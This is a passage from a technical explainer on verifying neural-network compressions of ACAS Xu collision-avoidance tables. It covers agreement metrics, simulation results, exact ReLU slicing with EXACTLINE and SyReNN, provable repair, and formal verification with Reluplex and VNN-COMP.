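$$Q(g,\tau,p,a) \approx \tilde Q(g,\tau) + \bar Q_{p,a}(g)$$

Only the term $\tilde Q(g,\tau)$ contains tau, and it is the same for all five advisories, so it can't affect which one is chosen. Apart from small effects of the mirroring, this version therefore chooses the same advisory at every tau. The offsets $\bar Q$ hold the lowest scores over tau, which should mostly come from small taus, where the danger is greatest. That would explain why the slice was right at a tau of zero and wrong at 60 seconds.

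Julian and colleagues describe the same weakness differently. They say the looser origami tables average the policies for different previous advisories, and so alert unnecessarily.

Anyone who had checked only the slice at a tau of zero would have approved a table whose best advisory differs from the original's in 11.61% of states. The compression method helps show which panels to check. Origami merges tables for different previous and new advisories, and the offsets leave out tau, so the panels should vary both the previous advisory and tau.

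A map of score errors can reveal problems before any advisory changes. For a head-on encounter with a tau of 20 seconds, the researchers coloured each point by the average error of the five scores. The origami table with a tolerance of 0.002, whose policy slices looked identical to the original's, had small errors on this map. For tables with larger tolerances, the errors grew with tau.

### Agreement rates and confusion matrices

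The table compares the study's aggregate results. The NMAC, alert and reversal figures come from more than 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, each weighted by how likely it was.

| Version | Shared remainders | Size | Best advisory differs | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | | over 2 GB | | 1.546 | 55.5% | 0.74% |
| Origami, 0.0003 | 15 | 813 MB | 0.34% | 1.545 | 55.5% | 0.74% |
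| Origami, 0.002 | 8 | 493 MB | 0.36% | 1.545 | 55.6% | 0.77% |
| Origami, 0.003 | 7 | 447 MB | 5.98% | 1.296 | 65.3% | 0.68% |
| Origami, 0.03 | 1 | 173 MB | 11.61% | 1.554 | 62.6% | 1.18% |
| Neural network | | 2.4 MB | 2.07% | 1.272 | 53.1% | 0.69% |

The percentage of differing advisories covers the whole state space, which no set of slices can do, but it doesn't show which advisories changed. A confusion matrix does. Its entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of states with table advisory $i$ in which the other controller issues $j$, so each row adds up to 100%. The overall agreement rate is an average of the diagonal entries,

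$$A = \sum_i p_i\,C_{ii}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of states in which the table issues advisory $i$.

COC usually dominates this average. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021) found in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* that COC makes up 95% of the advisories in the ACAS Xu table at ranges above 10,000 ft, but only 15% below 5,000 ft. A controller that never alerted would therefore agree with the table almost everywhere at long range. For the same reason, a network can differ from the table in only 2.07% of states overall while changing 6–10% of the table's turn advisories.

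Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the published ACAS Xu networks with the lookup tables, separately for clear-of-conflict (COC) states and states that needed a turn. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of the COC states but in only 57–70% of the turn states. If 90% of all states were COC, the network with the lowest agreement on turns would still agree with the tables in about 94% of states overall.

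Part of that gap may exist because the networks are decent copies of a different version of the table. They were trained on an early table with 120 million states in total, while the five tables in the 2026 comparison have nearly 90 million states each. A comparison like this measures the quality of the compression only if the table is the one the network was trained on.

For HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, Christensen and colleagues compared their networks with the original tables at every grid point and found average agreement of 99.65% and 97.77%. That left about 7,500 disagreements in the horizontal system and about 810,000 in the vertical one. They stored every disagreement in a small lookup table that the system consults before the network, so at grid points the combined system always issues the original table's advisory.

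In a full list of disagreements, scattered single points along the borders between advisories are expected from any approximation, but a dense cluster at one heading and one tau is worth plotting in its own panel.

### What the simulations added

In the 2016 simulations, the rate of differing advisories was a poor guide to safety. The origami table with a tolerance of 0.003 changed 5.98% of the advisories and had 16% fewer NMACs than the original, but many more alerts. The 0.03 version changed about twice as many advisories and had almost exactly the same NMAC rate as the original, but nearly 60% more reversals. The network changed fewer advisories than either table and had fewer NMACs, alerts and reversals than the original.

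The network's lead over the table looks real but not certain. Julian and colleagues give no error bars. If all encounters had equal weight, 1.5 million of them would contain about 232 NMACs with the table and 191 with the network. The difference of 41 is about twice its standard error if the two sets of results are independent. Using the same encounters for both controllers would make the comparison more precise, and unequal weights would make it less precise.

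The paper follows one encounter in which both controllers advise a left turn, the network slightly earlier than the table. The ownship that follows the table can't get past the intruder in time. It reverses too late to pass behind, and the encounter ends in an NMAC. The ownship that follows the network passes in front, and reverses near the end only to avoid turning too far and hitting the intruder. In a slice, the network's earlier advisory would appear as a slightly wider alert region, which most people would dismiss as smoothing.

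The network alerted less overall, even though alerting earlier often means more unnecessary alerts. The researchers say further analysis is needed to tell whether this reduction would hold across a broader range of geometries, because their encounters represent real airspace but concentrate on near misses.

### The 2018 networks, which matched in slices and flew worse

In the 2018 follow-up, Julian and colleagues also used slices to judge how far they could simplify a network. They removed its weakest connections 2% at a time. Removing 40% changed the head-on slice only slightly. At 60% the rate of wrong advisories had doubled, and at 80% the slice had changed drastically. The changes appeared all over the slice because a connection early in a network affects its output everywhere. Where origami errors appear, in contrast, depends on which inputs the method merges.

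Pruning didn't save enough computing time, so the researchers replaced the large network with 45 small ones, which were slightly faster than the table. They had also revised the table to reduce "split" advisories, in which the system declares COC in the middle of an encounter and then has to alert again. The example slice of the small networks matched the new table well, but their results in simulation, now with 10 million encounters, did not match the table's well.

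| Controller | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Split advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| COC penalty moved out of the training data | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| In-flight penalties included in training | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The first version had 25% more NMACs than the table. One cause was the sharp band in the COC score described earlier, which came from a penalty in the training data. Maps of the score error showed large errors throughout the plot. Moving the penalty out of the training data removed much of the problem. The slices again matched well, but there were still too many reversals.

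The slices didn't show the remaining cause because they left out the penalties that ACAS Xu adds in flight. After a strong turn, one of these penalties lowers the scores of COC and the weak turns so that the system doesn't end a strong alert too early. With the penalties applied, the table's strong-turn region around the ownship grew, but the networks' regions changed much less because the asymmetric loss had made their margins too wide. The fix was to compute the table's best advisory with the penalties included and use that advisory in the loss.

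The final networks had slightly fewer NMACs than the table (about 1,451 against 1,472 if all encounters had equal weight), a difference well within the statistical error, and slightly more reversals. Overall, they performed about as well as the table at a thousandth of its size. A comparison of slices should show each controller as it would fly, with every later adjustment applied.

### Judging a visible difference

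The score table can put a price on each difference. The score $Q(s,a)$ is the value of issuing advisory $a$ now and following the best policy from then on. If the network's policy $\pi_{\text{net}}$ picks a different advisory in state $s$, that single choice costs

$$\Delta(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s,\pi_{\text{net}}(s))$$

Both scores have to come from the table, since the network's own margins are unreliable. Shading the third panel by $\Delta$ instead of a flat colour makes most border slivers fade, because the two best scores are nearly equal there. The regions that stay dark are worth investigating.

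The same applies to much of the disagreement close to the ownship. Damour and colleagues found that their networks agreed with the table less often at short range, and that the table's costs for different advisories are very close at the shortest ranges. A patch of wrong colours next to the ownship can therefore look worse than it is.

A difference also matters only if aircraft get there. Under the table's own model, the total loss from using the network is

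$$J_{\text{table}} - J_{\text{net}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\Delta(s_t)\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward and the average runs over flights that follow the network. Each difference counts by its price and by how often the network's own flights pass through it. A difference with a price of 0.1 that occurs once in every ten encounters costs 0.01 per encounter, twice as much as a difference with a price of 50 that occurs once in 10,000. Most engineers would still look at the rarer one first, and they'd be right to, because a price of 50 probably includes collision risk, while 0.1 may be just an extra alert. The scores add the two together.

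Because $\Delta$ is never negative, no controller can earn more reward than an exact optimal policy under the table's own model. If the network really did better in simulation, the reason must be something the formula leaves out. Julian and colleagues point to the network's smoother interpolation between grid points. Sensor noise and the choice of measure are other possibilities, since counting NMACs is not the same as adding up rewards.

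The effect of a difference between the controllers is harder to predict in a particular encounter. The early left turn in the 2016 study decided whether the aircraft collided, even though it came at the edge of an alert region, where a difference usually has little effect on the expected outcome. This is possible because the expected outcome is an average over many possible continuations. For the same reason, one encounter in which the network does better is weak evidence that it is the better controller. Showing that takes many simulated encounters, ideally including all those in which the two controllers' advisories differ.

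### When the table is the problem

Even a network that matched the table perfectly would reproduce the table's mistakes. The table is optimal only for one model of how aircraft move and one set of penalties, and either could be wrong.

Boniol and colleagues checked their five ACAS Xu tables against ten requirements that earlier researchers had written for the neural versions. Four of the requirements failed in at least one table. Some of the requirements may be poor descriptions of good behaviour, so these failures don't mean that the tables cause collisions. Boniol and colleagues themselves ask whether the tables or the requirements should count as the truth.

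A network can differ from the table it was trained on and still have a stronger safety guarantee. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained networks on an early ACAS sXu table for small drones. The networks gave the same advisory as the table in 94.4% of states, and side-by-side head-on slices showed that they kept many of its features but not all. The researchers then calculated how much horizontal separation they could guarantee for each at one pair of speeds. When turn rates could be off by 0.1 degrees per second, the guarantee was 819 ft for the networks and 410 ft for the table, which is less than the 500 ft that defines an NMAC. These are cautious lower limits, so the table may well be safe, but an exact copy of it with the same lookup rule would have failed the proof that the networks passed.

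A close match between two controllers' slices also does not rule out collisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found near mid-air collisions with the 45-network version of ACAS Xu, even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight. In one, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the advisory turned it back.

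## How to find errors between the sampled points

A sampled slice shows the advisory only at its grid points, so the reader has to guess what it is between them. A plot 50,000 ft wide and 200 pixels across has a sample every 250 ft. At that spacing, a band of wrong advisories 100 ft wide and parallel to the grid has a 60% chance of falling between two rows of samples. A round pocket 100 ft across has an 87% chance of being missed. If the band lies at an angle, a few samples land in it, but they look like stray specks.

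Hitting every pocket of that size requires samples at most 71 ft apart, or about 500,000 points. Even the large ACAS Xu network could evaluate those in under 40 seconds. But nobody knows beforehand how narrow the narrowest feature is, so a spacing of 71 ft is as arbitrary as one of 250 ft.

### Which thin features matter

The controller also samples, deciding about once a second. In a head-on encounter at HorizontalCAS speeds, the intruder closes at 385 ft/s and crosses a 100 ft band in 0.26 seconds. About three times in four, no decision falls inside the band, so the controller never acts on it. A decision is more likely to fall inside the band when the relative motion is slower, as the table shows for an intruder that flies straight across.

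| Relative heading | Closing speed | Time in a 100 ft band | Chance of at least one decision there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180° (head-on) | 385 ft/s | 0.26 s | 26% |
| −90° | 272 ft/s | 0.37 s | 37% |
| −45° | 148 ft/s | 0.68 s | 68% |
| 0° (same direction) | 15 ft/s | 6.7 s | 100% |

In a slow overtake, the controller makes six or seven decisions inside the same 100 ft. The band's direction matters as much as speed, because even a head-on intruder can stay inside for a long time if the band runs along its relative path instead of across it. It would spend 13 seconds in a band 5,000 ft long directly ahead of the ownship. Thin features along the collision bearing therefore deserve the most attention, since every intruder on a collision course flies along them.

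A single wrong decision can do harm because the penalties for reversing a turn or ending it early discourage the controller from changing it. A strong left issued in a tiny pocket may therefore persist long after the intruder has left that pocket. A band of COC inside an alert region is usually milder because the controller can alert again a second later, though it may have needed that second if the intruder is close to the ownship. A sliver of strong left inside a weak left region makes the ownship turn harder in the same direction.

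### Why a ReLU network can be drawn exactly

Sampling isn't necessary for the kind of network used in ACAS Xu research. These networks consist of ReLU units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") or zero if it isn't ("off"). As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a linear function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The inputs fall into finitely many pieces, each with its own on-off pattern. Within a piece, the difference between two scores is also linear, so the border between two advisories is a straight line that can be found with a little algebra.

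Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, applied this to lines. Their method, EXACTLINE, takes two points in the network's input space and finds every place between them where a unit switches. If a unit's weighted sum is $a$ at one end of a segment and $b$ at the other, with opposite signs, the unit switches at a fraction

$$t = \frac{a}{a-b}$$

of the way along. EXACTLINE cuts the line at all such points for the first layer of units. On each resulting segment the inputs to the second layer are linear, so the method can make the same calculation there, and so on through the network.

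An example with one input shows why this beats sampling. In Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *SyReNN*, a small network computes

$$f(x) = \max(0,\,x-1) - \max(0,\,x) - \max(0,\,-x)$$

for $x$ from −1 to 2. Its units switch at 0 and 1, which leaves three segments. The values at their ends are $f(-1)=-1$, $f(0)=0$, $f(1)=-1$ and $f(2)=-1$, and $f$ is straight in between. Let $f$ be the score for a strong turn, and let a weak turn score −0.2 everywhere. The strong turn then wins only between −0.2 and 0.2. Six evenly spaced samples at −0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 all return the weak turn and miss the pocket. The exact method finds it from four evaluations.

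Larger networks have many more segments, but Sotoudeh and Thakur report that EXACTLINE often takes only seconds for networks with over 60,000 units, compared with 300 in the ACAS Xu networks.

### From a line to a plane

SyReNN, the tool the 2021 paper is named after, extends the idea to a plane. It starts with the slice's window as a single polygon, stored as a list of corners in counterclockwise order. If a unit's weighted sum is positive at some corners and negative at others, the tool cuts the polygon in two along the line where the sum is zero. It repeats this for every unit in the layer, then moves to the next layer.

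A network small enough to work through by hand appears in Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*. It has two inputs, three units and two scores:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x_2 - x_1 - 0.5), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\,x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0,\,x_2)$$

$$y_1 = h_1 + h_2 + h_3, \qquad y_2 = 1 - h_2 - h_3$$

Let $y_1$ be the score for a turn and $y_2$ the score for COC, and let both inputs run from −1 to 1. The second unit switches along $x_1 = 0$ and the third along $x_2 = 0$, so these two lines cut the input square into quarters.

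The first unit's weighted sum in the upper right quarter is −0.5 at (0, 0), −1.5 at (1, 0), −0.5 at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (0, 1). The sign changes halfway along each of the two edges that meet at (0, 1), so the cut runs from (0.5, 1) to (0, 0.5) and divides the quarter into a triangle and a five-sided piece. The same line also crosses both left-hand quarters, so the square is divided into seven pieces.

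Colouring a piece takes only the scores at its corners. For the five-sided piece, $y_1 - y_2$ is:

| Corner | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1 - y_2$ | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The two scores are equal at (0, 0.5) and at (0.5, 0), halfway along the bottom edge. The border between COC and the turn is the straight line joining those points. The other pieces extend the border down to (0.5, −1) and left to about (−1, 0.17). The complete border has three straight segments, with COC below and to the left of it, so the square contains no undetected pockets.

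In the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially, but Sotoudeh and Thakur did not see this in practice. They also tried the method in more than two dimensions, where keeping track of each piece's faces took too much work. This problem doesn't arise in two dimensions, because a polygon's list of corners also gives its edges.

### Pockets and a turn the wrong way in ACAS Xu

Sotoudeh and Thakur first used EXACTLINE on an ACAS Xu network in a head-on scenario, varying only the intruder's range. They found a stretch where the network advised strong left inside a region of weak left. Sampling along the same line missed it. They then drew many lines of constant bearing and constant range on one plot. This grid showed several patches of strong left and strong right where the network otherwise advised weak turns. Most of these patches did not appear in the ordinary sampled plot.

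The grid also showed a sizeable region behind and to the left of the ownship where an intruder caused a weak left turn towards it. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this potentially dangerous. The danger depends on the intruder's heading. If the grid used the same head-on heading as the single lines, an intruder behind the ownship is already flying away, and the turn is more of a nuisance than a threat. If a faster intruder were converging from behind, the turn could be serious. The full slice from SyReNN showed a third oddity, an asymmetrical border between strong left and strong right.

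Sotoudeh and Thakur judged these features by what a sensible controller would do and did not check them against the score table. An exact plot proves that a pocket exists in the network, but you need the table to tell whether training introduced it.

### The cost of an exact slice

SyReNN computed eight ACAS Xu slices, each with fixed speeds and a fixed relative heading. The comparison method, DeepPoly, divides the slice into boxes and calculates upper and lower bounds on each advisory's score over each box. If one advisory's lower bound is higher than every other advisory's upper bound, the whole box gets that advisory's colour. Otherwise the box stays white.

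| Slice | Pieces | SyReNN | DeepPoly, 625 boxes | DeepPoly, 3,025 boxes | DeepPoly, 10,000 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, slow | 33,200 | 10.9 s | 9.1 s | 43.2 s | 141.3 s |
| Head-on, fast | 30,769 | 10.2 s | 8.2 s | 39.0 s | 128.0 s |
| Perpendicular, slow | 37,251 | 12.5 s | 9.2 s | 42.9 s | 141.7 s |
| Perpendicular, fast | 33,931 | 11.4 s | 8.2 s | 39.2 s | 127.5 s |
| Opposite, slow | 36,743 | 12.1 s | 9.8 s | 46.7 s | 152.5 s |
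| Opposite, fast | 38,965 | 13.0 s | 9.5 s | 45.2 s | 147.3 s |
| Negative perpendicular, slow | 36,037 | 11.9 s | 9.5 s | 45.0 s | 146.4 s |
| Negative perpendicular, fast | 33,208 | 10.9 s | 8.3 s | 39.5 s | 130.2 s |

With 625 boxes, DeepPoly was slightly faster than SyReNN but left most of the interesting region white, meaning it could not determine the advisory there. With 10,000 boxes, it took 11 to 13 times as long as SyReNN and was still imprecise near the borders. The advisory in every coloured box is certain, however. The comparison is also a little unfair to DeepPoly, as Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge, because it is designed to answer yes-or-no questions about small regions with many inputs.

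An exact slice has about as many pieces as a 200 by 200 plot has pixels. Most of the pieces don't show in the picture because neighbouring pieces usually have the same advisory.

An exact slice takes 10 to 13 seconds on hardware like the 16 processor cores that Sotoudeh and Thakur used, so computing one for each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks would take less than ten minutes. There is little reason to rely on a sampled plot for any slice that appears in a report.

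### Repairing what the slice shows

Sotoudeh and Thakur also used exact slices to repair the network. Retraining on sampled points from a bad region does not guarantee correct behavior at the points between them. Exact slices divide the region into polygons on which the network is linear, so a requirement such as "weak right scores highest" holds throughout a polygon if it holds at every corner.

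Changing a weight normally moves the pieces. To prevent this, the method gives the network two copies of its weights, one that decides which units are on and one that computes the values. A repair changes only the second copy, so the pieces stay where they are, and the repair only has to be checked at finitely many corners, often well over 30,000. The algorithm looks for the single weight change that corrects the most corners, applies it, and repeats.

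Sotoudeh and Thakur made three repairs. "Pockets" replaced the isolated strong turns with the surrounding weak ones, "Bands" removed the weak left advisory behind the ownship, and "Symmetry" moved the border between strong left and strong right. The requirements also covered the parts of the slice that should stay the same, so few of them failed even before the repair. To see whether the repairs carried over, they checked a second slice with both aircraft flying 50 km/h faster.

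| Repair | Failed on the repaired slice, before and after | Failed on the faster slice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pockets | 0.4% → 0.006% | 0.7% → 0.3% |
| Bands | 0.4% → 0.02% | 0.3% → 0.2% |
| Symmetry | 11.5% → 3.0% | 11.1% → 4.4% |

Changing five weights nearly removed the pockets and the band from the repaired slice. On the faster slice, the same changes fixed only about half of the pocket failures and a third of the band failures. The symmetry repair also created a small region of strong right inside weak left on that slice, which is arguably worse than the lopsided border it was meant to fix.

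These repairs left some failures even on their own slice. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) addresses this with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. It finds the smallest change to one layer that corrects every corner, or proves that no such change exists. The test case was an ACAS Xu network that violates a published requirement allowing only two of the five advisories. The method completely repaired ten randomly chosen slices in 21.2 seconds, including 1.5 seconds to find the pieces, but only when it changed the last layer.

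The researchers then tested the repaired network on 5,466 violations from other slices and on 5,466 points where the original network had been correct. They compared the results with those of ordinary retraining on sampled points.

| | Provable repair | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Violations on other slices still wrong | 290 | 216 |
| Correct points that became wrong | 0 | 650 |
| Guarantee on the ten repaired slices | yes | no |

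Provable repair did much less damage and also fixed most of the other violations. About 5% of them remained, even though every point on the ten repaired slices was provably correct. A plane has no volume in a five-dimensional input space, so a proof for ten planes, or even a thousand, covers almost none of that space.

One way around this is to repair whole pieces of the input space rather than flat cuts through them. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) does this with REASSURE. On a HorizontalCAS network, both REASSURE and the 2021 provable repair method fixed all the faulty pieces they were given, but REASSURE also works with far more inputs. Both methods still need the faulty pieces to be found first.

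### Where exactness stops

An exact slice covers only one plane of one network's inputs, so finding errors at other values of the fixed inputs requires other methods. Even within that plane, three things can go wrong between the calculation and the finished picture.

Coordinate conversion is the most likely source of error. The ACAS Xu networks take range and bearing as inputs, so the pieces have straight edges on a plot of range against bearing. On a map of positions, an edge of constant range becomes an arc and a sloping edge becomes part of a spiral. Plotting code that converts only the corners and joins them with straight lines gets these edges wrong. For two corners 20,000 ft from the ownship and 20° apart, the straight line passes about 300 ft inside the true arc, an error larger than the pixel spacing at the start of this section. Adding extra points along each edge before converting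 it fixes this. The networks that take $x$ and $y$ directly don't have this problem.

For the same reason, EXACTLINE can't follow most straight flight paths, which are curves in range and bearing. Collision courses are the exception, and they are also the most useful paths to check. If neither aircraft turns, the intruder stays at a constant bearing while its range shrinks, so a single exact line covers its whole approach, as long as tau and the previous advisory stay the same.

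Rounding is a smaller concern. SyReNN uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can put a corner slightly out of place. This hardly matters for a picture, but for a formal proof, Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest repeating the calculation or checking its result with higher precision. The onboard network would also round its results, so when two advisories have nearly equal scores, it could still choose a different one than exact arithmetic would.

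The last problem is that the controller may include more than its network. Some additions are easy to include in the slice. An in-flight penalty that adds a constant to a score leaves it linear, and max-min fusion with fixed intruders only caps each score at a constant, which adds a few more cuts. Christensen and colleagues' system doesn't need an exact slice of the network, because it rounds its inputs to grid points and checking those points covers every case. Networks with smooth curves in place of ReLU units have no exact decomposition of this kind. These normally include the attention-based controllers for several intruders, because attention computes its weights with exponentials.

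### Cheaper checks and newer tools

When no exact tool is available, it makes sense to put more samples near the borders. A simple adaptive grid compares neighbouring samples and subdivides wherever they differ. This locates already detected borders more precisely, but it can't find a pocket that lies wholly between matching samples, which is the kind of error the search is meant to find.

Adaptive grids that use bounds avoid this problem by checking whole boxes instead of sampled points. In MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Network Using Adaptive Mesh*, the software tries to prove that the advisory stays the same throughout a box and splits the box if the proof fails. The example varies bearing and relative heading, with the intruder 15,000 ft away and the speeds from the Left Abeam encounter. After 45,565 boxes, the software had proved the advisory constant within boxes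 covering 99.0% of the plane. The borders between advisories lie in the remaining boxes, which were too small to split further. The size limit was 0.01 radians, or about 150 ft at that range, so a thin band of a different advisory could go undetected only right beside a border.

The check found a small enclosed region of strong right between weak right and COC, which MathWorks says may need further analysis or retraining. MathWorks picked one sample point from each region of the plot, and none lies in a matching region of strong left on the mirrored side. A correct policy should be symmetric, so the strong-right region is probably an artefact of training.

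*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) moved most of the work onto graphics processors and drew exact slices of much larger networks than earlier tools could. For a network with one layer of 1,000 units and 8 million weights, it found 132,000 pieces in 134 seconds. It also handled an image classifier with 138 million weights, taking about seven minutes per thousand pieces. Collision-avoidance networks are far smaller than either of these. The overview *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) still listed slices with more than two dimensions as future work.

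Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) have since listed the pieces of an ACAS Xu network with all five inputs varying, in *Hyperlyve*. Their tool, designed to prove that control systems are stable, finds the pieces of one layer, then divides each further on a separate processor core. It found 39,835 pieces in 8.0 seconds, while two competing tools took 350 and 1,212 seconds.

The count is barely higher than the 38,965 pieces in the busiest of the eight flat slices, and every piece of a slice is a cut through a different piece of the full space. The five-input region that Yarbrough and colleagues divided up must therefore be a small part of the network's range, so their result does not show that a whole ACAS Xu network can be mapped in eight seconds. A tool like this could still show how far a suspicious pocket extends in heading and speed, which no number of flat slices can determine exactly.

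## How to find errors outside the plotted slices

A slice shows the advisories at one relative heading and one pair of speeds, while a requirement on a controller usually covers a range of headings and speeds. One wrong pixel within that range refutes the requirement, but a slice with no wrong pixels doesn't prove it, even if the slice is exact, because it doesn't show the other headings and speeds. Sampling the whole range would be slow and would leave gaps between samples, as it does within a slice. Taking 100 values for each of the five inputs to an ACAS Xu network gives ten billion points, which would take about nine days to evaluate at 77 microseconds each.

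Formal verification covers the whole input range at once. It needs a numerical requirement and a verifier, which is a program that searches for an input that violates the requirement.

### From an observation to a property

Suppose a slice suggests that the controller "turns away from an intruder on the left". Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten formal properties for the 45 small ACAS Xu networks, and the fifth is close to this observation. In words, it requires a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left. In numbers, it looks like this:

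| Part of the sentence | Condition |
|---|---|
| Which network | previous advisory COC, tau 0 |
| "near" | range from 250 to 400 ft |
| "from the left" | bearing from 0.2 to 0.4 rad (11° to 23° left) |
| "approaching" | relative heading from −3.141592 to −3.136592 rad |
| (speeds) | ownship 100 to 400 ft/s, intruder 0 to 400 ft/s |
| "strong right" | strong right has the lowest score |

The lowest score wins because these networks output costs. The verifier receives the opposite of the requirement. If $B$ is the box of inputs in the table, it looks for

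$$x \in B \quad \text{with} \quad Q_a(x) \le Q_{\text{strong right}}(x) \quad \text{for some other advisory } a$$

There are four other advisories, so this can run as four separate searches.

The property's numerical bounds cover much less than its verbal description. The heading range is only 0.3° wide, so the intruder flies almost exactly opposite to the ownship and, if neither turns, passes 50 to 156 ft to its left. The bounds exclude an intruder crossing from the left at a right angle. They enclose about six billionths of the network's input space, all of it within 500 ft at a tau of zero, where the aircraft are already in an NMAC by the usual definition. A proof of this property shows that the network is consistent in one small region, but it shows very little about whether the network avoids collisions.

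Widening the box can bring in states where the property is wrong. At a relative heading of −90°, a left turn is the right response to some intruders on the left, so a property that required right turns there would produce counterexamples in which the network behaves well. It helps to draw the proposed box on a few slices first and keep it away from the borders between advisories, where a tiny shift in the network would violate the property without doing much harm.

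### What a verifier does

The 300 ReLU units of an ACAS Xu network allow up to $2^{300}$ on-off patterns. Searching for an error is easy within any one pattern, but there are too many patterns to try them all. The Reluplex algorithm avoids trying every pattern by treating the values before and after each unit as separate variables, which may temporarily violate the ReLU function that relates them.

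*Reluplex* illustrates this with a toy network that computes $y = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$. The task is to find an $x$ between 0 and 1 that gives a $y$ between 0.5 and 1. The algorithm starts with every value at zero. Because $y$ is too low, it raises $y$ to 0.5, which requires raising the first unit's output to 0.5 too. That unit now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which is impossible, so the algorithm raises its input, and therefore $x$, to 0.5. The second unit's input becomes −0.5, which is consistent with its output of 0. All the constraints now hold, so $x = 0.5$ is a solution. The algorithm found it without considering the on and off cases separately. In the ACAS Xu experiments, it did so only for units that it had already tried to repair five times.

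The best current tools instead bound the scores over a whole box of inputs, as DeepPoly does. If the bounds are too loose to give an answer, the tool splits the box, or splits one unit into its on and off cases, and computes new bounds for each part.

A verifier can return three kinds of answer:

- **UNSAT**: no input in the box breaks the property, so the property is proved.
- **SAT**: the property fails, and the verifier supplies an input that breaks it, the counterexample.
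- **Timeout or unknown**: the search ended without a result, which is no evidence either way.

The names are easy to misread. The search is for a violation, so "unsatisfiable" is the good result.

### The ten ACAS Xu properties, 2017 to 2026

*Reluplex* includes a head-on slice of the networks' advisories and warns that the slice was drawn from a finite set of samples, so wrong advisories could exist elsewhere. It checks ten properties to find such errors. The table lists the main conditions and the 2017 results. "Oncoming" means a relative heading within about 2.5° of head-on, and much closer for most properties.

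| | Situation | Requirement | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | beyond 55,947 ft; ownship at least 1,145 ft/s, intruder at most 60 ft/s | COC score at most 1,500 | all 45 | 41 proved, 4 undecided |
| 2 | as in 1 | COC is not the worst advisory | 36 with a previous advisory other than COC | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples |
| 3 | 1,500–1,800 ft ahead, oncoming, both fast | not COC | 42 | all proved |
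| 4 | 1,500–1,800 ft ahead, same direction, slower than ownship | not COC | 42 | all proved |
| 5 | 250–400 ft, slightly left, oncoming | strong right | after COC, tau 0 | proved |
| 6 | 12,000–62,000 ft, over 40° to either side, oncoming | COC | after COC, tau 0 | proved |
| 7 | any position, heading and speed | no strong turn | after COC, tau 100 s | undecided |
| 8 | behind and to the right, similar heading, both fast | COC or weak left | after weak left, tau 100 s | counterexample |
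| 9 | 2,000–7,000 ft, slightly right, oncoming, both slow | strong left | after weak right, tau 5 s | proved |
| 10 | beyond 36,000 ft, over 40° to the left, oncoming, both fast | COC | after strong left, tau 20 s | proved |

The searches that reached an answer took about ten days of computing in total. Property 5 took over five hours, even though it covers only a tiny box of inputs. Reluplex could not settle Property 7, which covers its network's entire input space and is the closest of the ten to a general requirement.

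A failed property can mean the requirement was wrong. After seeing the 35 counterexamples to property 2, the researchers decided the behaviour was acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may give COC a poor score even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8, however, was a real error. The network's output differed from its lookup table there, simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

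These searches have since become routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 ACAS Xu searches, each limited to 116 seconds. Three tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) resolved all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, so the five cases left undecided in 2017 now have answers. Many proofs finish well within the limit, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists many run times of one to three seconds for the fastest tool. Engineers can also run the whole set in MATLAB, without a research tool, by using MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*.

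Not all 47 counterexamples are dangerous flaws. The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, which adds 15 searches that the 2017 researchers left out. In six of these searches, the property forbids COC for an intruder directly ahead even when the aircraft have a minute or more before they lose vertical separation, and COC may well be right then. If the 2017 answers were correct, 11 of the 47 counterexamples come from these 15 searches and the five that were undecided in 2017.

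Verifiers can also give wrong answers. On the ACAS Xu set, the organisers penalised three other tools for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, one of them once, another three times, and an early prototype 46 times. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but most tools provide no comparable way to check a proof. Since a search now takes seconds, repeating each proof with a second, independent tool is a quick precaution.

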